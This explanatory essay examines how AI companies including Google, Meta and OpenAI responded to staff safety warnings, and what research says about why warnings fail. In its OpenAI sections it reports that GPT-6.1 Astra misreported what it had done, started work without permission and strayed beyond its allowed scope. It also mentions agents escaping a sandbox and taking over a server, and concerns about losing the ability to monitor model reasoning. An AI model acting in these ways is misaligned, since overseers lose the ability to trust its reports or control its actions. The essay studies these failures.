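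The concern is unusually well documented because Jones raised it under his own name and CNBC successfully repeated his tests, so readers do not have to rely on his judgement of whether the images were harmful. The account of what happened inside Microsoft between December and March depends much more on his word.

Jones's case is also the only one of the four in which the warning came entirely after release. He was asking Microsoft to withdraw a product that people already used, which is harder to do quietly than postponing a launch. Microsoft had already refused his main request when it referred him elsewhere, so a stricter reader could count the case as a refusal.

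### A partial fix at Google

Shortly before Google introduced its chatbot Bard in March 2023, it asked employees to try it. One called Bard "a pathological liar". Another said its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third said its scuba diving advice could cause serious injury or death. The comments appear in Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers.

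Google had already relaxed its standards. ChatGPT's success led Google's leaders to declare a "code red" in December 2022. That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, called a meeting of the group that reviewed products against the company's AI principles. Google scored products in several categories before release. Products still had to score 100 per cent for child safety, but Gennai suggested that 80 or 85 per cent might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. This differs from the normalisation of deviance at NASA, because Gennai proposed the lower standard openly and gave the pace of releases as the reason.

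In February, an employee posted in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, but a post in a discussion group is not an escalation, because nobody in particular has to answer it. In March, members of Gennai's own team formally warned in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready and could cause harm.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai then overruled the evaluation. She disputed this, saying the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the resulting analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with more training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

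Both accounts could be accurate. Gennai mentions passing on only an analysis built from the list of risks, so the senior leaders may have seen every danger the reviewers identified without learning that the reviewers thought Google should wait. Google has not published the evaluation or the version that went to the leaders, which together would show whether that happened.

By Google's account, the conditions made its response a partial fix. A disclaimer helps someone who can check an answer before relying on it, but does less for a diver who follows bad advice. Employees also told Bloomberg that leaders thought the public might forgive the flaws of products labelled "experiments", so the label protected Google as well as its users. The staff who objected would probably call the response a refusal, because they had asked Google not to launch Bard and it did.

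Some employees believed that Google had done sufficient safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Others thought the public should get new technology early because feedback would improve it faster. The investigation includes no cases of people harmed by Bard's advice.

Bloomberg's reporting on Google is now more than three years old. At the time, two employees said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for sensitive subjects and some work for cloud customers. Pichai promised better launch procedures a year later, after the Gemini failures, but neither the reporting nor his promise shows how Google reviews launches in 2026.

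### Explicit refusal at Meta

Meta offers AI companions, chatbots with a personality that users can talk to as they would to a friend or partner. On 27 January 2026 Reuters reported on internal documents from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. According to the documents, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved letting minors use companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions.

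Staff worried about children using the companions and, separately, about adults creating romantic characters under the age of 18. One employee objected to the latter in a message quoted by The Western Journal, a conservative news site.

Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* describes an exchange in which one employee told another that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" that could turn the AI features off, and that the leaders of the generative AI group had resisted. The same documents show that Zuckerberg did not want the AI companions to have "explicit" conversations with minors. He apparently preferred to limit what the companions could say rather than let parents turn them off.

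A parent who can turn the feature off does not have to rely on the model to follow content limits. Documents shown at the trial suggest that Meta's chatbots did not reliably follow them. Meta's own testing found that the chatbots failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation nearly 70 per cent of the time, according to *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*, a news report from the trial. If Meta ran the tests after Zuckerberg's decision, though, they cannot show what he knew when he made it.

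Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". The messages are good evidence of what employees wanted and believed at the time. But the state's lawyers chose which messages to file, and none came from Zuckerberg, so they show his views only as colleagues described them. The state's broader claim, that Meta was "driven by Zuckerberg" when it rejected its safety staff's advice, is an allegation.

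Meta later changed its written rules on what the chatbots could say, but under pressure. Senator Markey's office noted in a letter to Zuckerberg that Meta had used the rules internally, including their examples of conversations with children, and revised them only after Reuters made them public. At both X and Meta, a change that staff might have welcomed came after publicity.

The two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives about weak monitoring in 2026 also received a refusal, if the Times's account is right.

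### Hurried tests in 2024 and what has changed

Three anonymous employees complained that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests to meet the date of GPT-4o's first release, in May 2024, according to a Washington Post report summarised by Ayag on the news site Rappler. One said that the company "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokeswoman, said that the company "didn't cut corners" but accepted that the process had been stressful for staff.

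Their complaint may be fair, but they made it to a newspaper two months after the launch. Ayag does not mention anyone telling a manager before the launch that the tests were inadequate, so there is no management response to classify.

OpenAI's formal checks look stricter now. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, OpenAI describes "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", meaning that a poor result can keep the model from the company's own staff as well as from customers. In August OpenAI had slowed the model's development because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may be the first time a leading AI company has done so over cyber risks.

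Anonymous complaints from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to the tests OpenAI runs today. They are still relevant to deadlines, because the answer the two employees reportedly received in 2026 also put the release schedule first.

### Releases that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the intended successor to GPT-6 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October. The confirmation came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models. The Wall Street Journal first reported the news.

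The new model wrote better than its predecessor and completed more long tasks without help. But it was more deceptive, and did not always tell users the truth about what it had and had not done. It sometimes started work without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and communicating what it had done, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

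Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and preventing "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. A model that works harder to get round obstacles may also get round a restriction that its user meant to keep. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness but got worse at staying within scope.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays the Journal's account, credits the safety team with identifying the problems. No published account describes an employee who argued for holding the model back, an executive who wanted to release it, or the person who made the final decision. The safety team ran the tests its job required, the model fell short, and the company acted on the result, so the case is better evidence of a working procedure than of successful dissent.

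After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to heed testers' doubts even when the metrics look good. The GPT-6.1 Astra case did not test that promise because the model's metrics were bad.

OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to be careful that week. It had just paused training of its most capable models after further incidents, and technology executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Having GPT-6 Astra already on the market also made a delay easier to accept. According to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), OpenAI still expects to use the delayed model as a base for further training and to study the root causes of its behaviour.

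Staff may have had more influence on an earlier decision. In March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely postponed an "adult mode" that would have let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) reports internal objections over safety and mental health, unacceptable error rates in the age-checking software, and advisers' warnings that the feature could become a "suicide coach".

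Those objections were only one factor. Investors also had doubts, and OpenAI was cutting back on secondary projects. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), which summarises the Financial Times, reports that the company said it wanted to do long-term research on how intimate chats with AI affect people. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither shows whether the staff's concerns alone would have been enough to end the plan.

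### What the published cases can show

Silence, referral, a partial fix and refusal affect the person who gave the warning very differently. An employee who is refused at least knows that someone considered the warning and can decide whether to take it further, while one who hears nothing cannot tell whether it arrived. The difference was small for users, because in all four cases the product reached them, or stayed available, without the main safeguard or delay that staff wanted.

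These groupings are tentative. Bard is a partial fix by Google's account but a refusal by its reviewers' account, and the Microsoft case could also be classed as a refusal. The Grok case has no known response, partly because X and xAI would not talk to reporters.

A larger difficulty is that the public mostly hears about warnings that managers rejected before a scandal. Suppose staff at each of two companies raise 200 concerns in a year. Managers at the first company act on 180 and reject 20, five of which precede a scandal. Managers at the second act on only 20 and reject 180, most of which come to nothing, but again five precede a scandal. If journalists uncover all of these cases, newspaper readers see five stories about each company, although the first acted on 90% of its warnings and the second on 10%.

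Companies also choose what to disclose, and they favor accounts that reflect well on them. OpenAI made its head of safety systems available to explain why it had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but it has not named the executives who reportedly turned down the two employees' request. Hardly anyone reports the warnings that proved wrong, so outsiders cannot calculate how often staff are right.

The cases show that several large companies launched products, or kept them on the market, after staff had described a specific danger. They do not establish how common this is, and they cannot be used to rank the companies, because a company missing from the list may listen to its staff more or have staff who talk to reporters less.

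### The Tumbler Ridge attacker's account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded 27 others in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at its secondary school. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, and some of its staff had wanted to report her to the police. Their concern was about a user rather than a model's behavior.

In a letter to the Canadian government dated 26 February, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy described how the company had handled a user's account (O'Leary, 2026, *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon*). An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, explaining that it "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold".

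The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Summaries of its article disagree about who made the decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* says that management decided not to alert the police. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, writes that some employees urged leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders declined. Fortune (2026) reports that the employees themselves decided not to. In Fortune's version, no one overruled anyone, and the case is a judgement call that went wrong.

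The lawsuits make the most serious claims. Michigan Public (2026) describes a complaint, brought on behalf of a badly injured 12-year-old girl, alleging that a safety team urged management to notify the authorities and that leaders deactivated the account instead. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that newer complaints allege OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The plaintiffs say that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation.

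If that is true, a team responsible for the company's image rejected the advice of the team that investigates threats. No court has tested the claim. Global News' *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* reports that the claims in the first group of lawsuits, which seven families filed in April, have not been tested in court either.

In its letter, OpenAI described its threshold for calling the police as planning that was credible "and" imminent, while The Standard quotes it as a "credible or imminent" plan. If either condition was enough, the investigators' alleged finding of a credible threat would have met the threshold, and leaders would have broken their own rule by not calling the police. If both were required, leaders could have accepted the finding and still followed the rule without calling, because someone may be dangerous without planning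 an imminent attack.

Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year that describe gun violence, and the owners of five intend an attack. A threshold low enough to report every account would send the police to 9,995 people who were writing fiction, venting or asking idle questions, and some of them might come to harm. But in this case OpenAI had already separated the account from most of the others. Human reviewers had picked it out, the company had judged it bad enough to ban, and a dozen employees had debated it.

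OpenAI has since loosened the rule. Global News reports that O'Leary described a "more flexible" threshold, adopted by the company "several months ago" on the advice of experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Her wording suggests that the change came before the attack, but it could have helped only if OpenAI had then reviewed accounts it had banned under the old rule. The company also says it discovered the attacker's second account only after the shooting, although it had a system meant to catch banned users who return.

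Sam Altman apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge in April for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

On 21 September the province sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco, claiming that one phone call could have prevented the attack. Whether it could have depends on what the police would have done with the information, which nobody can know. The province's attorney general says in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* that provincial officials have asked to see the conversations and OpenAI has refused. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the employees who wanted to call the police read the danger correctly. If the lawsuits reveal a written recommendation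 from June 2025, it will be better evidence than any account published so far.

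## Why a warning fails to change a decision

The warnings described so far failed at different points. Some never reached anyone with the authority to act, as at OpenAI in May 2026, while others did but were rejected, as messages in the court file suggest happened at Meta. Fixing one kind of failure would do little to fix the other, so it helps to divide the path of a warning into six steps. Someone notices a problem, speaks up, and gets the message to a person with authority. That person weighs the warning and decides what to do. Later, someone checks how the decision turned out.

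If each step in a chain of six works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works only 53 per cent of the time. Making one step perfect raises that to 59 per cent. In practice, the steps also affect each other, because staff who have seen managers dismiss warnings may stop giving them.

Most research on why warnings fail to change decisions comes from spaceflight, ordinary offices and troubled computer projects. The experiments studied people such as students and NASA staff, not AI developers, so each finding needs a separate argument for why it would apply to an AI company.

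### Noticing

People can stop noticing a fault because they have seen it many times and nothing happened. The sociologist Diane Vaughan popularised the term "normalisation of deviance" for this in her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas inside the booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F (2°C).

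Vaughan at first thought this was misconduct. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the official commission's report had made it look like the work of "amoral, calculating managers". She then found in the National Archives that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and consistently followed it. After each flight, engineers worked out what had gone wrong with the seals and fixed it, for example by adding a heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. The engineers who objected on the night before the launch did not have enough data to change that judgement.

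Those engineers had noticed the cold. The failure to notice came earlier, when trouble with the seals stopped counting as a sign of danger.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found the same pattern in NASA's attitude to foam. This is weaker confirmation than it seems because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Board's report that compares the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history.

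Peter Madsen, a business professor at Brigham Young University, studied problems recorded during two decades of unmanned NASA flights. Staff were less likely to report near misses when NASA's safety climate was poor, and reporting improved when the agency put safety above other goals, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). When a manager sees few reports, therefore, operations may be safe or staff may have stopped reporting problems.

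AI developers can fall into the same process. Researchers expect models to cheat on tasks, and they patch each case much as NASA's engineers repaired the seals. But NASA flew much the same design each time, so a safe flight was at least some evidence about the next one. A new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so ten harmless escapes by a weaker model are poor evidence about a stronger one. Normalisation is therefore harder to justify in AI than at NASA, though it may be just as tempting.

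### Speaking

Someone who notices a problem may keep quiet about it. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued that powerful forces in many organisations cause employees to withhold information about potential problems. They treated this organisational silence as a collective habit. Even an employee who is not timid may keep quiet if everyone around her believes that speaking up is unwise.

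Employees stay silent because they expect to suffer for speaking up and expect it to change nothing, according to *Sounds of Silence*, an NYU Stern summary of two researchers' work. It cites an Industry Week survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. In the researchers' own interviews with working MBA students, 85 per cent had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work.

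That last figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because most people who have worked for several years can probably remember one such occasion. Institute for PR's *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*, a summary of a 2003 paper by Milliken, Morrison and a colleague, gives the same percentage for 40 full-time employees. If these are the same interviews, 85 per cent means 34 people. The reasons they gave are more useful than the percentage, and the belief that raising an issue would make no difference came third, according to the Harvard Business Review extract in NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence*.

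The percentages come from other industries and are more than twenty years old, but employees at an AI company could easily hold both beliefs. Researchers whose skills are in demand may be less afraid of being fired. Staff may be more inclined to think that speaking up is futile, particularly if they hear that colleagues took a concern to top executives and were told that release dates came first, as reportedly happened to two OpenAI employees. It is unclear how common silence is at AI companies, because nearly all the public cases involve someone who spoke up.

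### Routing

A concern must also reach someone who can act on it, and this can take a long time. When large projects go wrong, senior managers often need weeks or months, and sometimes years, to become fully aware of it, wrote Keil, Smith and colleagues (2004), in *'Why didn't somebody tell me?'*

Vaughan found a similar problem at NASA and called it structural secrecy. The structure of an organisation can keep information from people even when nobody is trying to hide it. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary of her findings, *Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), knowledge was scattered among separate groups, and a tendency towards secrecy within each group made this worse.

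Messages also lose detail on their way to senior staff. In an invented example, an engineer writes that agents on separate tasks are passing each other files, which should be impossible, and that she does not know how many agents are involved. Her manager tells the security team that agents have misused a file server. The security team tells its director that it has fixed a flaw in a file server. All three messages are true, but the director has no reason to ask about the agents.

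This research probably applies well to AI companies, which divide work among research, security and product teams and have commercial reasons to limit who knows about an unreleased model. The reviewers' advice against launching Google's Bard may have been lost this way.

Some filtering is necessary because a chief executive cannot read every concern that thousands of employees raise. A company can reasonably let a junior manager close a minor complaint, but it takes a greater risk when it lets her close one she does not understand, or when nobody above her can find out that the complaint existed.

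### Weighing

Studies of failing computer projects distinguish between staff who withhold bad news and managers who hear it but carry on. *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) examined why staff are reluctant to report bad news. The manager's failure to respond is known as the deaf effect.

Cuellar, Keil and Johnson tested the deaf effect in a role-playing experiment (*The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, 2006). Decision makers who saw the bad news as relevant were willing to scale back the project. The messenger's credibility and gender strongly influenced whether they saw it as relevant, so the same facts could lead to a different decision if a different person reported them.

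Cuellar (2009) described how the effect arises in a later dissertation, *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*. Decision makers who doubt the messenger and think the project is unlikely to fail tend to consider the report irrelevant, and then ignore or overrule it. They do so more often if they have an illusion of control or think their workplace is highly political, perhaps because the warning then seems politically motivated.

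The listener matters as well as the messenger. Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, found that men were more willing than women to take risks and less likely to perceive them, which made them more likely to turn a deaf ear. (In this research, "escalation" means committing more resources to a failing project, not passing a concern upwards.)

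Participants in these role-playing experiments had no launch date to meet and no colleagues to disappoint, so the results reveal little about how strong the effect is in a real company. A manager also has a selfish reason to listen to a report that her computer project is failing, because the failure threatens her own success, but a safety warning may be about a product that is doing well. The testers who felt a vague unease about the April 2025 ChatGPT update, for example, were objecting to a model that users liked. A manager who considers only whether a launch will succeed could honestly think such a warning irrelevant, so the deaf effect may be stronger for safety warnings than for the project reports that researchers have studied.

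It is sometimes reasonable for a manager to discount a warning because of who gives it. Someone who has predicted disaster before every launch for three years gives a manager less information than someone who has objected once. But to judge credibility this way, the manager needs to know how the earlier warnings turned out, and memory of that is unreliable.

### Deciding

A manager may take a warning seriously and still make a bad choice because a recent near miss has reassured her. In the first study in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They gave similar ratings after a success and a near miss, and a significantly different rating only after a failure.

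Dillon and Tinsley then tested how near misses affect later decisions. In one experiment, students with payoffs at stake ran the daily operations of a vehicle and could consult estimates of damage to its wheels. According to their online supplement, everyone received data on failures, but only one group saw a final paragraph about near misses. In these experiments, people who had near-miss information chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, although they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

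That last result matters because some reassurance can be rational. Suppose a manager thinks that escaped agents cause outside harm in either 10 or 50 per cent of cases, and considers the two figures equally likely. Her overall estimate of the risk is 30 per cent. After one harmless escape, she should give the lower figure a probability of about 64 per cent, which reduces her overall estimate to about 24 per cent. A change this small would rarely justify a much bolder decision. Dillon and Tinsley considered such updating as an explanation for their results, but concluded that people made riskier choices because the risk felt lower.

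Whether a near miss changes a decision depends largely on how people describe it. In later work, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin distinguished "resilient" near misses, which people credit to good precautions, from "vulnerable" ones, which they put down to luck. *Interpreting near misses*, an AIHA article on risk communication, describes these as mostly two ways of seeing the same event. For example, if an agent gets out of its sandbox but attacks nobody, a report can emphasise that staff fixed the flaw within a day, or that the agent happened not to find a way into other systems.

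OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July 2026 believing it had fixed the flaw that let agents take over an internal server, which is how a resilient near miss tends to look to the people involved. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments help explain how the restart could have happened without recklessness, though they cannot show how OpenAI's staff reasoned. NASA staff rated near misses much as students did, so experience of dangerous work may offer little protection. A company could guard against the effect by requiring every near-miss report to describe what would have happened with slightly worse luck.

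### Following up

After a manager overrules a warning, someone should check whether the manager was right. But people have little reason to check unless something goes wrong, and by then hindsight bias distorts their judgement.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the classic 1975 experiments on this bias. Baruch Fischhoff gave students a roughly 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and four possible outcomes. He told one group nothing about the result and told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened, so three of those four had false information. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description. In two further experiments, he asked students to set aside what they knew about the result.

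| What students had to estimate | Students | Average effect of knowing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| How likely the reported outcome had been | About 370 | 10.8 percentage points higher |
| What they would have said without knowing the outcome | 80 | 9.2 points higher |
| What other students, who did not know the outcome, had said | 94 | 8.7 points higher |

In one version, students who did not know how the war had ended gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. In all 24 such comparisons in the first experiment, those told of an outcome rated it more likely than those who were not, whether or not the report was true.

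Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won rated the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" as highly relevant, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it much lower. An old alert can likewise seem more important after a break-in.

Later replications had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a successful one from 2021 with 890 participants and two failures from 2024 and 2025. The successful study was much larger than Fischhoff's original and found a moderate effect, so hindsight bias is probably real, but its size is less certain than the 1975 figures suggest.

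In those figures, learning of an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it, on average. At that rate, a danger that deserved a 10 per cent estimate beforehand would be put at 18 per cent afterwards. Students reading about a distant war may differ from investigators reading about their own company, but a hindsight effect of this size would not make an unforeseeable accident look obvious or excuse a manager who had received a clear warning of serious danger.

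Hindsight bias affects those who gave warnings as well as those who rejected them. In a related study that Fischhoff describes, people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. An employee may therefore sincerely remember a mild doubt as a firm warning, and a manager may sincerely remember having had doubts of her own.

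Hindsight bias also makes it harder to learn from an accident. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes it as a form of overconfidence in which people underestimate how much they have to learn. A company that decides the danger was obvious may replace the manager who missed it without changing the review procedure.

### When managers are right to overrule

Managers who ignored a correct warning can partly defend themselves by saying that it looks obvious only in hindsight, but they have a better defence if most of the warnings that reviewers flag are false alarms. At a hypothetical company, staff raise 400 concerns a year, 4 of which precede a serious incident. A review team flags 3 of those 4, along with 10 per cent of the other 396, or about 40. Only 3 of its roughly 43 flags, or 7 per cent, point to a real danger.

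These reviewers are 7.5 times as likely to flag a concern that precedes an incident as one that does not. Most of their flags are still false alarms because serious incidents are so rare.

Suppose the company pauses work after every flag, and every justified pause prevents an incident. It then pauses about 43 times to prevent 3 incidents. This is worthwhile only if an incident would do more harm than about 14 pauses. If a justified pause works only half the time, the threshold doubles to about 28.

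A manager at this company who overrules a flag will be right 93 per cent of the time. Pausing in most weeks of the year would waste time, and staff might come to treat pauses as a formality. The reviewers would also lose some of the credibility they need when the danger is real. Fischhoff considered it "both unfair and self-defeating" to condemn people for errors in a fallible system without admitting that it is fallible and trying to improve it.

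This is a strong defence of a manager who examines a warning and decides against a pause, but a poor defence of one who overrules warnings out of habit, because luck can look like good judgement for a long time. If 3 of the 43 flags are real, a manager who overrules 10 at random has a 44 per cent chance of overruling none of the real ones, and she may then take the ten good outcomes as proof of her judgement.

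### Responses short of a pause

In the calculation so far, a manager can only pause or carry on. In practice, she could also order a quick check, such as the blind comparison of answers that OpenAI could have run before the April 2025 ChatGPT update, or have engineers cut an agent's access to a shared server while the rest of the work continued.

Suppose checking a warning costs a twentieth as much as a pause and clears four out of five false alarms. The company then pauses only when the check does not clear the warning.

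| Policy | Total cost, in pauses | Incidents prevented | Cost per incident prevented, in pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on all 400 concerns | 400 | 4 | 100 |
| Pause on every flag | 43 | 3 | 14 |
| Check every flag, pause if the check does not clear it | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| The same, but the checks wrongly clear one real danger | 12 | 2 | 6 |

Checks make it worthwhile to take far more warnings seriously. Even if the checks miss one of the three real dangers, preventing an incident costs less than half as much as it would if the company paused on every flag.

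Pausing on every flag leads to about 31 more pauses than the policy in the last row and prevents one more incident. If an incident would do more damage than 31 pauses, the company should pause first and investigate while work is stopped. The damage from a pause also varies widely. Holding up one evaluation for an afternoon does little damage, while delaying an announced launch may do a great deal, so it is usually least disruptive to act on a warning early.

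### Recording refusals

A manager who rejects a warning could spend a few minutes writing down the concern, her reason for rejecting it, how likely she thinks the danger is, and when someone should review it. After Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people misremembered their own predictions about the trips, so a written estimate is a more reliable guide than memory to what a manager believed. The record also lets investigators judge her decision on the information she had at the time.

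A company that refuses to pause can see what happens when the work goes ahead, whereas if it pauses and no incident follows, nobody can be sure whether the pause prevented one or was unnecessary. Even so, it would take years to measure what share of real dangers the reviewers catch. If they caught 3 out of 4, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent.

Records also let managers combine weak warnings. At the invented company, an unreviewed concern has a 1 per cent chance of preceding an incident, which rises to 7 per cent once a reviewer flags it. If a second, equally accurate reviewer independently flags the same concern, the chance rises to about 36 per cent. Two people who have read the same alert are not fully independent, so the real increase would often be smaller. But a manager can combine the flags only if she knows about both, and by OpenAI's account its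 response leaders knew of neither sighting of the agents' message board.

Lawyers may object that a written refusal is the evidence a plaintiff would look for after an incident. This risk is real, and it gives managers a reason to keep their entries vague. But a manager who rejected forty false alarms for good reasons could use the same records to defend herself.

### Losses large enough to justify false alarms

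Whether 14 pauses is a lot depends on what the company pauses. If each pause stops one team's test for a day, 14 pauses take up less than three weeks of that team's work. The investigation and legal demands that followed the Hugging Face break-in probably cost OpenAI more than many short interruptions to a single test.

The comparison is much harder if each flag would delay a major launch. Fourteen delayed launches could ruin a company, and few incidents so far have done damage on that scale. Pausing a launch for every flag is therefore hard to justify unless the possible harm is extreme, but there is still a strong case for quick checks.

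Much of the harm also falls on people outside the company. Suppose an incident harms the company as much as 10 pauses would, and harms outsiders as much as 20 would. Pausing on every flag would be worthwhile overall, because the total loss of 30 is above the threshold of 14. But a company that counts only its own loss of 10 would carry on. Its managers could hear the warning, judge the probability correctly and avoid every bias described above, and still make a choice that leaves outsiders worse off.

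## What happens to staff who raise concerns

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers call that a pretext and say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers.

All three worked on teams concerned with safety or with making models follow human intentions, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the METR and Redwood Research investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni says he also worked on the case. The three later wrote a letter crediting Wang with coining "pacing", the term for slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up. Over a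 thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July calling for such a slowdown.

### The concerns they had raised

The researchers worried most that companies would lose the ability to read their models' written reasoning, which OpenAI had relied on to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak had led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this ability. By the summer of 2026, some AI company staff were discussing new model designs that could reason longer while writing down fewer steps.

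The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal urging companies not to adopt such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak says he also complained internally that METR would not get enough access for its investigation.

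On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

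Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three researchers deny being the source and say they dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and top executives.

### Conflicting explanations

By their own accounts, the researchers heard three different reasons.

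| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets before sharing it |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's e-mail | She had asked OpenAI to remove her old access, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once |

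The fired researchers say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says he believes OpenAI really fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what’s outlined in the letter", and that OpenAI does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. They declined to give details because the company generally keeps employment matters private. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work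 with an outside evaluation group.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that OpenAI did not object to Wang's access to the executive's e-mail in itself. If so, it presumably objected to something Wang did with what she read, but Wang says she did not share it.

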